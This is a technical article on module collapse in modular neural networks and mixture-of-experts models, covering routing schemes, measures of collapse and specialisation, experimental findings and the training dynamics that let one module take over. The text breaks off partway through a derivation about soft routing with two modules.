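# Module collapse in routing networks and other learned modular architectures

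## Modules, routers and the ways they can fail

A modular neural network consists of separate sub-networks, called modules, and a learned router that decides which modules process an input. Each module has its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Older papers call the router a gate or a controller. A monolithic network is not divided in this way. The modular design goes back to the late 1980s, and some of the largest language models now use it. For example, Kimi K2 chooses eight of 384 modules for each token (a word or a fragment of one), and 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

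In most such networks, the designer supplies the modules and the router but does not assign a function to each module. The designer expects a division of labour to emerge from training, but often it does not. In module collapse, the router sends nearly all inputs to one or a few modules and leaves the rest unused. Other networks use every module without any of them specialising.

Soft routing runs all the modules and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. With M modules the result is y = p₁y₁ + … + p_M·y_M, where y_m is the output of module m and p_m is its weight. The router usually computes a score s_m for each module and sets p_m = exp(s_m) / Σ exp(s_j), so the weights are positive and add up to one. Hard routing runs only the selected modules. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) places the scheme of most current language models between the two. In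 that scheme, the router picks the k modules with the highest scores, and the layer takes a weighted average of their outputs.

In joint training, the router and the modules learn at the same time from the same examples. Under soft routing, gradient descent (the standard method, which nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error) can train the router too, because the output changes smoothly with the weights the router assigns to the modules. Under hard routing, a tiny change in the router's parameters usually doesn't change which module is selected, so the gradient is zero and the router needs another training signal, such as a reward for correct answers. In both cases, the best module for an input depends on what the modules have learned so far, which depends on the inputs the router has sent them. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges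 of Modular and Compositional Computation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem and report that some networks never get past it and stay at chance performance.

### One pass through a routing network

A routing network picks modules one after another and applies them to a state h, a list of numbers that starts as the input x. At each step, the router takes h as input, sometimes with meta-information (a label attached to the example, such as the name of its task), and chooses either a module or a stop signal. If it chooses module i, the network replaces h with fᵢ(h), and the router chooses again. If it chooses to stop, the network outputs the current h. For example, an input that passes through module 3, then module 1, then module 3 again produces the output f₃(f₁(f₃(x))).

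The first version, introduced in *Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017), instead runs for a fixed maximum number of steps. Its router also reads the step number and can choose a "pass" action, which moves to the next step without changing the state. With N modules available at each of d steps, there are N^d possible paths, so four modules and three steps give 64. Each path is in effect a different network, although the paths share modules.

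Once the network produces an output, the training procedure compares it with the right answer and adjusts the modules on the chosen path by gradient descent. The router gets a reward of +1 for a correct classification and −1 for a wrong one. Modules off the path do not change, so a module that the router never picks never learns.

### Three families

The oldest family is the mixture of experts, a layer of parallel modules (the experts) under one router. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues fixed by hand the number of experts, the architecture of each and the input to the router. Training set the weights of the experts and the router, and so determined which expert handled which inputs. To get the experts to divide the work, they had to change the error function. Let d be the right answer, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ the weight the router gives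 that expert. If training minimises ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖², the error of the combined output, each expert learns to correct the error left by the others, and many experts end up involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues turned to Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖², which compares each expert's output with the full answer separately. An expert then gains weight on a case if its error is below the weighted average of all the experts' errors, and loses weight if its error is above it. Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that adapts the best-fitting expert fastest early in training. On a task with four vowels spoken by 75 people, mixtures of four and eight experts needed on average 1,124 and 1,083 passes over the data to reach the target error, against 2,209 and 2,435 for two monolithic networks, with the same 90% accuracy on new speakers.

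Neural module networks were developed for visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about an image. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) fixed the structure by hand. They defined five types of module: one finds things in the image and marks them on a heatmap, one transforms a heatmap, one merges two heatmaps, and two turn the result into an answer. An existing grammatical parser and a few rules convert each question into a layout, which specifies how the modules connect. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" one module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. Another module shifts the circle marks upward, the merging module keeps the places marked on both heatmaps, and the final module checks whether any remain. Training sets only the weights inside the modules. It adjusts all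 the modules together, using questions, images and answers but no correct heatmaps.

Andreas and colleagues wrote that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective", but the layouts must supply much of it, since the module for red runs only when a question mentions red. A separate network that reads the question also contributes to the final answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the modules produced it. This original design has no learned router. Later versions learn the layout by reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Visual question answering* (2025).

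Routing networks leave the most to training. The designer fixes the inventory of modules, the maximum number of steps, the reward and the information the router receives. Training determines both the modules' parameters and the sequence of modules applied to each input, whereas much earlier work fixed one of these and learned the other. Rosenbaum and colleagues built their 2017 system for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several prediction problems at once. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset they split into 20 tasks, it matched cross-stitch networks, an earlier method that learns how much parallel networks should share features, in 85% less training time. In one of their main designs, each task had its own routing agent, selected by the task label, so the labels supplied with the data determined part of the routing.

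### What builders hoped to gain

The motive for modularity in 1991 was to reduce interference between tasks. When one network learns several tasks, an update that helps one can undo progress on another, which Jacobs and colleagues blamed for slow learning and poor generalisation. Updating only the modules that handled an example preserves what the other modules have learned. The same problem arises in multilingual language models, where Pfeiffer and colleagues note that training signals from different languages conflict. Similar tasks should still share a module so that they benefit from each other's data.

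A second attraction of modules is that they can be reused in new combinations. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a language with no annotated data for dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words). A builder can train one module on Guaraní text and another on parsing in other languages, then combine them to parse Guaraní, which no training example covered. Answering correctly on new combinations of familiar parts is called systematic generalisation.

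Savings in computation have driven the recent growth of the field. If a layer holds N experts of equal size and runs k of them for each token, it uses only a fraction k/N of its expert parameters on that token. For Kimi K2, that is 8 out of 384, or about 2%. This saving does not depend on specialisation. A layer whose experts all learned the same thing would run just as fast but waste most of its memory.

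People also hoped to inspect such a network one part at a time. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on interpretable clustering, uses the definition from Murdoch and colleagues (2019), under which a model is modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently of the rest. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, write that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network decomposes into smaller modules. But separate parameters do not guarantee separate functions, and a module that handles a bit of everything is no easier to interpret than a monolithic network of the same size.

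Good performance does not show that a system's modules have specialised. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) point out in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* that a modular system can outperform a monolithic one for other reasons, such as being easier to optimise.

### Three failures in one example

Suppose a network receives two numbers and a symbol for one of four tasks: add them, subtract them, multiply them, or return the larger. It has four modules, A to D, each large enough to learn one task well. The training set has 1,000 examples of each task. The builder wants A to add, B to subtract, C to multiply and D to return the larger number. If the network learns this division, damaging B will impair only subtraction.

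If the router sends all 4,000 examples to A, the network has collapsed. Module A must fit four tasks into the space for one, while B, C and D keep their random starting values. The network is then effectively a small monolithic one with three unused modules, and the tasks interfere with each other again. This usually happens because one module starts out slightly better, so it gets more examples and therefore more training. Collapse can also be partial. Mittal and colleagues built synthetic tasks with exactly as many modules as rules, and they show a trained network in which one module never activates and another covers two rules. In the arithmetic network, C might go unused while D both multiplies and returns the larger number.

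An idle module is not always a fault. In every simulation that Jacobs and colleagues ran with four or eight experts on their vowel task, all but two or three experts ended with weights of effectively zero. The task needed no more, because its four vowels form two overlapping pairs that a couple of simple experts can separate. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, saw the same thing with ten vowels and counted it as a benefit, partly crediting the loss of surplus experts for the mixtures' good performance on new speakers. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, applied a stricter standard to a network that had to learn both what an object is and where it is. They called it unsatisfactory for one module to learn both tasks, even successfully, because the work would not be divided. (In their simulations the two tasks always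 went to different modules.) Whether idleness counts as failure therefore depends on whether the data contained a task for the idle module, which is easy to tell with four arithmetic tasks but much harder with human language.

A router can use all its modules equally without any of them specialising. Each module receives 1,000 examples, as in the ideal network, but each batch contains 250 additions, 250 subtractions, 250 multiplications and 250 comparisons, so every module has to fit all four operations into its limited capacity. Counting how often the router picks each module cannot distinguish this network from the ideal one; only breaking down the choices by task can. Less obviously, the router may split the examples by an irrelevant feature, such as the size of the first number. To rule this out, Mittal and colleagues built a comparison model whose router sees only the symbol for the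 rule, so the numbers cannot affect its choice.

This failure matters most in large language models, because their training commonly includes a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for using experts unevenly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, observe that balancing methods mainly control how much each expert is used, not what it learns. They describe two symptoms: different experts produce nearly identical activations for the same token, and nearly identical inputs go to different experts. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) attributes the redundancy mainly to many experts seeing similar sets of tokens. When the router's preferences are almost uniform, a slight change in the input is enough to send it to a different expert. Balancing is useful in practice because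 uneven load leaves some processors waiting for others, but Li too warns that an even load is not in itself a sign of useful specialisation.

Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns a set of reusable behaviours called options. Rosenbaum and colleagues noted in 2019 that "option collapse" covers two cases: the agent uses only one option, or all its options come to mean the same thing. These cases need separate names because a penalty on uneven use directly discourages leaving modules idle but does not by itself make the busy ones differ.

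Overfitting by routing requires a longer path. If the router in the arithmetic network makes six choices in a row, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible paths, more than there are training examples. If some of the training answers are wrong, the router can send each example down a separate path that happens to produce the recorded answer, even when that answer is a mistake. The training error drops and every module is in use, but the network gets new sums wrong. The 2019 paper illustrates this with points scattered around a straight line and three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. Chains of one to three such modules give 19 different slopes. A router that reads the input can pick a different slope for each stretch of the data and fit the noise, although one slope would be right for all the points. Rosenbaum and colleagues had encountered such overfitting several times in their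 own work. They attributed it to this freedom to build very local solutions and said they could only speculate about remedies.

They also proposed that collapse and overfitting are opposite ends of one scale, which they call the flexibility dilemma. A router that cannot distinguish different kinds of input treats them all alike and collapses, while one that draws too many distinctions gives each example its own path and overfits. Balanced use without specialisation does not clearly fit on that scale. A router that sent each of the 4,000 sums to one randomly chosen module would use all four modules evenly and memorise nothing, but every module would still do all four tasks.

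## Measuring collapse and specialisation on tasks with known rules

It is hard to judge whether a network's modules have divided the work correctly when the correct division is unknown. Mittal and colleagues therefore generated synthetic data in which each example follows one of R rules and is labelled with that rule. Each of their modular networks has exactly R modules, so specialisation is perfect when every rule has a module to itself. They trained about 20,000 networks and measured how close the modular ones came to this.

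### The tasks and the four networks

In the simplest tasks, an example consists of a rule label c and two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The label is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to R. The numbers come independently from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. The right answer is

y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

where α_c and β_c are two constants that belong to rule c. Suppose rule 1 has the constants 2 and −1, and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3. The inputs 1 and 3 then give −1 under rule 1 and 9.5 under rule 2. The regression version of the task asks for y itself, and the classification version asks only for its sign. The numbers have the same distribution under every rule, so only the label shows which rule applies.

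Mittal and colleagues designed two harder families of tasks for other kinds of module. The first is for modules built from attention, the mechanism language models use to look up related tokens. Each rule in this family is a particular way of searching a sequence for two matching tokens and combining what they contain. The second is for recurrent modules, which read a sequence step by step and maintain a running state s. Each rule c updates the state differently, using sₙ = A_c·sₙ₋₁ + B_c·xₙ, and the rule can change at every step.

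They compared four kinds of network with roughly the same number of parameters. All four receive both the input x and the label c:

- The monolithic network is a single network that computes the answer from x and c.
- The modular network uses soft routing. Each module produces a score along with its answer, and the scores set the weights, so the modules themselves act as the router.
- The label-only network is the comparison model mentioned earlier, with a separate router that sees only c.
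- The oracle network does not learn its routing. It gives module c a weight of one and all the others zero.

Given enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the modular one can, the modular network can compute anything the label-only one can, and the label-only network can compute anything the oracle can. The last step holds because a label-only network whose router copies its input is the oracle. So if a learned network does worse than the oracle, training failed to find the perfect division, even though the network could represent it.

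The experiments used 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rules. For each number of rules, they covered five network sizes, two versions of the task (regression and classification), five random sets of rules and five random starting points, giving 1,250 runs for each kind of network on each family of tasks. Counting the two variants of the attention tasks separately, there were four families, so the four kinds of network had 20,000 runs in total. Every training step used 256 new examples, so the networks had no repeated examples to memorise. Training lasted 100,000 steps on the simplest tasks and 500,000 on the others.

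### Scoring the routing

Let p(m) be the average weight of module m over all the data. If the modules share the work evenly, every p(m) is 1/R. The two measures of collapse are

Collapse-Avg = R/(R − 1) · Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R · min p(m)

Collapse-Avg adds up how far each underused module falls below an equal share. It is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when only one module is used. Collapse-Worst depends only on the least used module and reaches 1 if any module is never used.

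Neither formula mentions the rules. To measure specialisation, the experimenters build a table A with a row for each rule and a column for each module. Each entry is the average weight of that module on examples of that rule. Alignment is the distance from this table to the nearest perfect one, in which every rule has its own module:

Alignment = min over P of d(A, P)

Here P runs over all one-to-one matchings of rules to modules, and d is the sum of the absolute differences between entries, divided by a constant. With 32 rules there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Mittal and colleagues do not give the constant. If we divide by 2R, the largest value the sum can take, the score is the average share of each rule's work that goes to the wrong module under the best matching.

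The other main measure asks how much you learn about the rule from knowing which module was active:

Inverse mutual information = 1 − (1/log R) · Σ p(m, r) · log[ p(m, r) / (p(m)·p(r)) ]

The sum over all pairs of a module m and a rule r is the mutual information between module and rule, where p(m, r) is how often the two occur together. It is zero if module and rule are independent, and log R if the module determines the rule. Low scores are good on all these measures.

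In an example with four equally likely rules and four modules, module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, module 4 handles rules 3 and 4, and module 3 handles nothing. Modules 1 to 4 are therefore used 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2 of the time. Only module 3 falls short of its fair share, by 1/4, so Collapse-Avg is 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3. Collapse-Worst is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. The best matching has to assign rule 3 or rule 4 to module 3, so one rule in four is matched to a module that doesn't handle it, and alignment is 0.25.

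Each rule occurs a quarter of the time and always goes to the same module, so each term in the mutual information simplifies to 1/4 · log(1/p(m)). With base-2 logarithms, rules 1 and 2 contribute 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits each. Rules 3 and 4 contribute 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits each, because seeing module 4 active leaves two possible rules. The total is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the inverse mutual information is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

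| Routing with four rules and four modules | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Module 3 idle, module 4 takes two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Module 1 takes every rule | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Random, all modules equally likely for every rule | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Random routing scores perfectly on both collapse measures but as badly as total collapse on both specialisation measures, so an experimenter needs one measure of each kind. The two collapse measures also respond differently to the number of modules. If one module is idle and another covers its rule, Collapse-Worst is 1 with either four or 32 modules, but Collapse-Avg drops from 1/3 with four to 1/31 with 32.

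A fifth measure, adaptation, tests how module usage changes when some rules become more common than others. The experimenters draw many random mixtures of rules. For each, they sort the rule frequencies and the module usage from smallest to largest and add up the absolute differences between the two lists. Suppose the four rules occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the example with the idle module, usage becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the differences add up to 0.2. A perfectly specialised network would score 0. Random routing would use each module a quarter of the time and score 0.4.

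### Which networks won

For every task and network size, Mittal and colleagues averaged the error over the five starting points and counted the network with the lowest average as the winner. The oracle won 61.4% of the time, the label-only network 20.5%, the monolithic network 10.8% and the modular network 7.3%. In a direct comparison of the last two, the modular network won 59.6% of the time, but on the tasks where it did, one of the better-routed networks usually beat them both. The margins were often small.

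The figure of 59.6% is an average, and the paper's appendix shows large differences between the tasks. In the paper's "shifted" tests, the inputs vary more widely than in training, and the sequences have 30 tokens or steps instead of 10.

| Modules and task | Oracle comes first of four | Modular beats monolithic | Modular beats monolithic, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (feed-forward), classification | 76.0% | 89.6% | 83.2% |
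| Simple (feed-forward), regression | 64.8% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Attention, classification | 61.2% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Attention, regression | 42.8% | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Recurrent, classification | 64.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Recurrent, regression | 77.6% | 13.6% | 5.6% |

On recurrent regression, the learned modular network loses to the monolithic one about six times out of seven, even though the oracle wins most often on this task. The correct division was therefore most useful on the task where joint training made the worst use of it. Modularity also didn't help more on shifted data, where its defenders expect the largest benefit. Pooled over all the tasks, the modular network beat the monolithic one 60.5% of the time on shifted data, almost the same as on familiar data. These were mild tests, though, since they didn't involve new combinations of rules.

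With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the others and sometimes better. The oracle's advantage was largest with many rules, and it also learned faster. But collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Collapse-Worst rose partly because a network with more modules has more chances to leave one idle, but that doesn't explain why Collapse-Avg rose too.

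The router in the label-only network receives only the information it needs, and all it has to learn is to send each of R symbols to a different module. This network collapsed less than the ordinary modular network and specialised slightly better, but it remained far from the oracle and also got worse with more rules. Irrelevant input therefore accounts for only a small part of the failure. Most of the failure probably comes from how the router and the modules learn together. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) cites the study for a similar point, that modules are often underused, and proposes a learning rule to align them with the structure of the task.

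The oracle assigns the rules correctly, but it also runs a single module at a time, while the label-only network can blend several. Some of the oracle's advantage over the label-only network may therefore come from not blending modules.

### Testing the conclusion beyond the original tasks

The study made the problem easier than it is in practice by using unlimited data, noiseless answers, equally common rules and the right number of modules. Joint training failed even under these conditions, which is a strong result. But because the data was unlimited, the study couldn't test one of the main arguments for modules, that they should need fewer examples.

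Other experimental choices may have made the learned networks look worse than necessary. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), but used generic values that seemed to work decently. They also left out load-balancing losses, though they suggested them as a possible remedy. The finding is therefore about plain joint training, and a tuned network with a balancing loss might do considerably better. The study tested only soft routing, so it doesn't show whether hard routing collapses more or less.

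Later work has mostly changed the setting rather than repeated the experiment. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the closest successor on real text. It trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own. The languages serve as the rules, and a reference router that assigns tokens by language serves as the oracle.

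The best reference router achieved a lower error than every learned router in the comparison, even though the learned routers used load balancing. This supports the original conclusion, but forcing every token to go to its language's experts gave the worst result of all. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language and don't belong to any one language's experts. The best reference router fixed the routing for only about half the tokens, those that a separate classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the model learn the rest. Every example in the synthetic tasks belongs to one rule, but with real text the experimenter has to find out which parts of the data have a correct module at all.

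Falke and colleagues use two measures that correspond closely to the earlier ones. Expert utilisation is Σ min(f_i, 1/E), where E is the number of experts and f_i is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives. It equals 1 − (E − 1)/E × Collapse-Avg, so it falls as Collapse-Avg rises, and the four-module example above scores 0.75. Routing purity is the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts.

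Two other results from 2026 are evidence against a general rule that correct routing improves performance. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares ordinary training, training with a load-balancing loss, and training with a loss that rewards sending each task to its own expert. Tasks stayed spread over the experts under the first two methods and were clearly matched to experts under the third. All three reached similar accuracy, though the third did slightly better when there were more experts. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) gives a more direct counterexample in networks that predict how a system changes over time. An oracle version with four experts, given the system's true regime throughout training, had a higher overall error than a network with a single expert. The paper attributes this to the architecture, which blends the experts'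 internal update rules, so that improving one regime makes another worse.

The finding about collapse still holds, but these results limit what we can conclude from it. A correct division helps if the modules can use it and if sharing parameters between the rules was hurting the network's performance, as it seems to have been when Mittal and colleagues used many rules.

Experimenters can also apply the specialisation measures to real images, using class labels in place of rules. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, calculated the mutual information between an image's class and the module selected for it, across 100 classes. Their training method used no labels for the modules, yet classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. In *Mixture-of-Experts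 Models in Vision* (2026), networks with load balancing used their experts evenly, and most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes. Learned routing can therefore produce visible specialisation, but the score depends on which labels are used. A network that consistently routed images by background colour would be specialised, but could still score badly on object classes.

### Reuse inside monolithic networks

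A monolithic network might develop modules by itself, as groups of weights that each do a particular job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, devised a way to look for them. They trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. Then they trained a mask, a list of yes-or-no decisions about which weights to keep, on one part of the task. A penalty pushed the mask to drop every weight that this part did not need, and the remaining weights were the module for it. They tested whether different functions used different weights, and whether a function that occurred twice used the same weights both times.

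A network that learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on a symbol in the input, specialised to some extent. Its middle layers used largely separate weights for the two operations. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

In one experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. One adding module could have done both sums, but the network learned addition twice. With only the weights needed for a + b, it got all of those sums right but only 1% of the c + d sums, the same as guessing. With only those weights removed, a simple feed-forward network still got 94% of the c + d sums right, and a recurrent one got all of them. Whether two calculations shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation.

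The experimenters then made reuse as easy as they could. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Relearning the first layer would be enough to undo the shuffle, so all the later layers could stay the same. They reset the first layer for every task so that it always had room to do this. The network still used mostly new weights until it ran out of them. When they biased the masks towards keeping old weights, the later layers did share weights across tasks. As with Mittal and colleagues' modular networks, ordinary training didn't find the better solution that was available.

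This matters for systematic generalisation. In the SCAN dataset, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. If the network had learned general rules for words like "twice", the other commands in the subset would have been enough for the mask to keep them. But the masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in a recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump action. The network had apparently learned separate weights for particular combinations.

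One proposed explanation is that reuse requires routing. To use one adder for two sums, a network must bring numbers from different places to the same weights in the same format. In a monolithic network, the weights that move the data also transform it, and learning to do one without the other seems difficult. A routing network has a separate mechanism for moving data between modules, which is an argument for building modules in explicitly.

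These small networks were trained without any pressure to use fewer weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, added such pressure. They trained a monolithic network on five related calculations, including a + b, a·b and a(a + b), with a penalty on weight size that drives many weights to zero. They scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single calculation. In the deepest of the three sets of weights they measured, the typical score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first set remained mostly shared. They also extracted the parts for individual calculations and, without retraining, connected them along a different path to rebuild a composite calculation. These findings make the earlier result look less like a fixed property of monolithic networks. The parts can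 be reused, but the researchers did the reconnecting, so the experiment doesn't show that the network reuses them itself.

### Duplicate modules

The network that learned addition twice shows that two modules can both be in use and still do the same job. Damirchi, Agostinelli and Jamshidi (2023) argue in *Independent Modular Networks* that diverse use of the modules therefore doesn't rule out collapse, because several modules may encode the same concept and conventional detection methods can't detect this.

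Mutual information can also fail to detect duplicate modules. In a network with eight modules and four equally common rules, each rule could be split evenly between two modules. Every module would then receive one eighth of the examples, so there would be no collapse. Every module would also handle only one rule, so knowing the module would reveal the rule completely, and inverse mutual information would be a perfect 0 even though half the modules were copies. Routing purity has the same problem. It didn't arise for Mittal and colleagues because they used as many modules as rules. In that case, if two modules share a rule, some other module has to handle more than one, and the score rises. The builder of a large network usually doesn't know how many distinct jobs the data contains, so can't match the number of modules to it.

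Damirchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with their own network. It reconstructs pictures of a cube, cylinder, sphere or capsule, using five modules that can each store one shape and five others that adjust properties such as colour and size. A penalty discourages modules from encoding overlapping information. All five shape modules were used, so counting the modules in use would not have revealed the problem. But two of them handled only cubes, taking 29% and 43% of the cube pictures, and a third handled the remaining cubes and every cylinder. With five modules for four shapes, one had to be idle or redundant, so this is not a severe test of the penalty. An extra training signal that identified the shapes made the division much cleaner, though one shape still had two modules and another module received almost no pictures.

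Duplicates could also explain why spreading the work sometimes brings no benefit. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained networks with seven experts to recognise emotions from text, speech and movement. In the basic version, a typical input effectively used only 1.88 experts. Sharing information between the three kinds of data before they reached the experts raised this to 3.25 and gave different emotions different main experts. Accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the variation between runs. Three of the basic runs had routing records. In the most collapsed of these, two experts were the main choice for 99.1% of the test examples and three were never the main choice, yet that run had the highest accuracy of any basic run. With six runs per version, the experiment could rule out a gain of more than about seven points,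 but not a gain of two or three.

Their main measure also needs care, because it gives perfect specialisation and complete collapse the same score. It counts the experts that share the work on each input and then averages over inputs. A network that uses one expert per input therefore scores 1, whether it picks different experts for different inputs or the same expert every time. Rossigneux and Haroun distinguish the two cases by calculating selection entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices are spread, both for each input separately, where it should be low, and for the average over all inputs, where it should be high.

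The shares of test examples that each expert received confirm that the basic version of the emotion network had collapsed. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the more even version was no better because its experts had not learned complementary functions and produced much the same outputs, even though the router treated the inputs differently. They inferred this from the unchanged accuracy. A direct test would run several experts on the same input and compare their answers.

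## Why one module takes over during training

Collapse usually begins with a small difference between modules that training then enlarges. The router picks the slightly better module more often, and the extra examples improve that module, so the router picks it even more often, until it stops trying the others. Rosenbaum and colleagues trace the early lead to random starting values or to one module's better results early in training. According to *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), small random differences in parameters or training batches are enough to separate even near-identical modules. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes the same loop in an image classifier with eight experts, where a common load-balancing loss failed to stop it.

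The loop also spreads from one input to similar ones, as Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva showed in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026). They studied layers in which the router gives expert i a score rᵢ·x, the dot product of its router weights rᵢ and the input x, and runs only the k experts with the highest scores. An input x changes rᵢ only if expert i ran on it, and always by a multiple of x. Adding c·x to rᵢ changes the score of another input x′ by c(x·x′), so a successful choice also raises the expert's score on inputs that resemble x. The same training step adjusts the expert's own input weights along x. In three open language models, tokens with higher router scores did produce stronger responses inside the chosen experts. This process can give each expert its own group of inputs if the inputs form distinct groups, but if they all have a lot in common, one expert's score can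 rise on all of them together.

### A hard-routing example

Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate collapse with points around two straight lines and three modules that each fit a line. As a numerical example, suppose half the examples lie exactly on y = 2x and half on y = x, and each module multiplies x by its own slope w. If x² averages 1, a module's mean squared error on a line of slope s is (w − s)². The router can distinguish the two lines and sends each line's examples to the module with the lowest error on that line.

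| Module | Starting slope | Error on y = 2x | Error on y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| C | −4 | 36 | 25 |

Module A wins on both lines, so it receives every example. One line moves its slope towards 2 and the other towards 1, so it settles at 1.5, with an error of 0.25 on each. Two modules with slopes 2 and 1 would have no error. But B and C receive no examples and keep their starting slopes, so switching either line to one of them would increase the error a lot.

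The router can escape this collapse through exploration, which means occasionally choosing a module other than the one it currently ranks highest. Suppose it sends some examples from the first line to B. With a step size of 0.05, an average update moves B's slope w by 0.05 × 2(w − 2), a tenth of its distance from 2. After n updates the distance is 3 × 0.9ⁿ, and B becomes the better choice once this drops below 0.5. That takes 18 updates (after 17, the distance is still 0.5003). If the router tries B on 2% of examples, it needs about 900 examples from the first line to make those updates. If exploration ends sooner, the router continues to send both lines to A.

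### Out-of-date estimates and unstable training

In all 18 of those trials, B does worse than A would have, and its average error is 2.57. A router that scored B by this average would rate it ten times worse than A, even though B had by then become better than A.

Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a router's estimate of a module becomes outdated as the module learns from other inputs. Some routers store an estimate of how well each module does on each kind of input, and update it only when they try that pairing. Suppose examples from a third line, with slope 2.1, have trained B to a slope of 2.1. B's error on the first line is now 0.01, but the router's estimate is still 9 because it hasn't tried B on that line since the start. Outdated estimates can lock the router into its early choices. A possible remedy is to rate each module relative to the average result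 for that kind of input, so that general improvement during training doesn't favour the module the router keeps choosing. Storing old trials and learning from them again, a common technique in reinforcement learning, doesn't work here because the modules have changed since those trials.

Early in training, none of the modules does anything useful yet, so the router has no basis for crediting a good answer to one module over another. The modules also receive such varied examples that one update can undo another. In a network with several routing steps, a change at one step disrupts the later ones. For example, if the router replaces module 2 with module 3 at the first step, every later module receives a kind of input it has not been trained on.

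Collapse ends this instability, because a router that always makes the same choice gives the chosen modules a steady supply of inputs. When Rosenbaum and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 without task labels, most training algorithms from one family became stable only by collapsing. In their experience, lowering the router's learning rate effectively stabilized early training but was not a general solution.

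### Soft routing with two modules

Under soft routing every module learns from every example, so the loop is weaker. Let p be the weight of module 1 and 1 − p the weight of module 2, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the two modules' losses (their errors on the example), and suppose that training minimises the weighted sum

L = p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₂

This is the form that Jacobs and colleagues adopted in 1991 to make experts compete. The gradients for the router's score and for the modules' parameters w₁ and w₂ are

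dL/ds = p(1 − p)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

dL/dw₁ = p · dℓ₁/dw₁

dL/dw₂ = (1 − p) · dℓ₂/dw₂

If module 1 has the lower loss, the first gradient is negative, so training raises s and gives module 1 more weight. In the other two gradients, each module's weight scales its learning, so the extra weight tends to make module 1 improve faster and gain still more weight. But a worse module usually has a steeper loss, which works against this feedback loop.

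With small steps and a learning rate of 1, ℓ₁ falls at the speed p(dℓ₁/dw₁)² and ℓ₂ at (1 − p)(dℓ₂/dw₂)². In the example with slopes, if both modules are learning the same line, the squared gradient is four times the loss. The gap ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ therefore grows only if

p/(1 − p) > ℓ₂/ℓ₁

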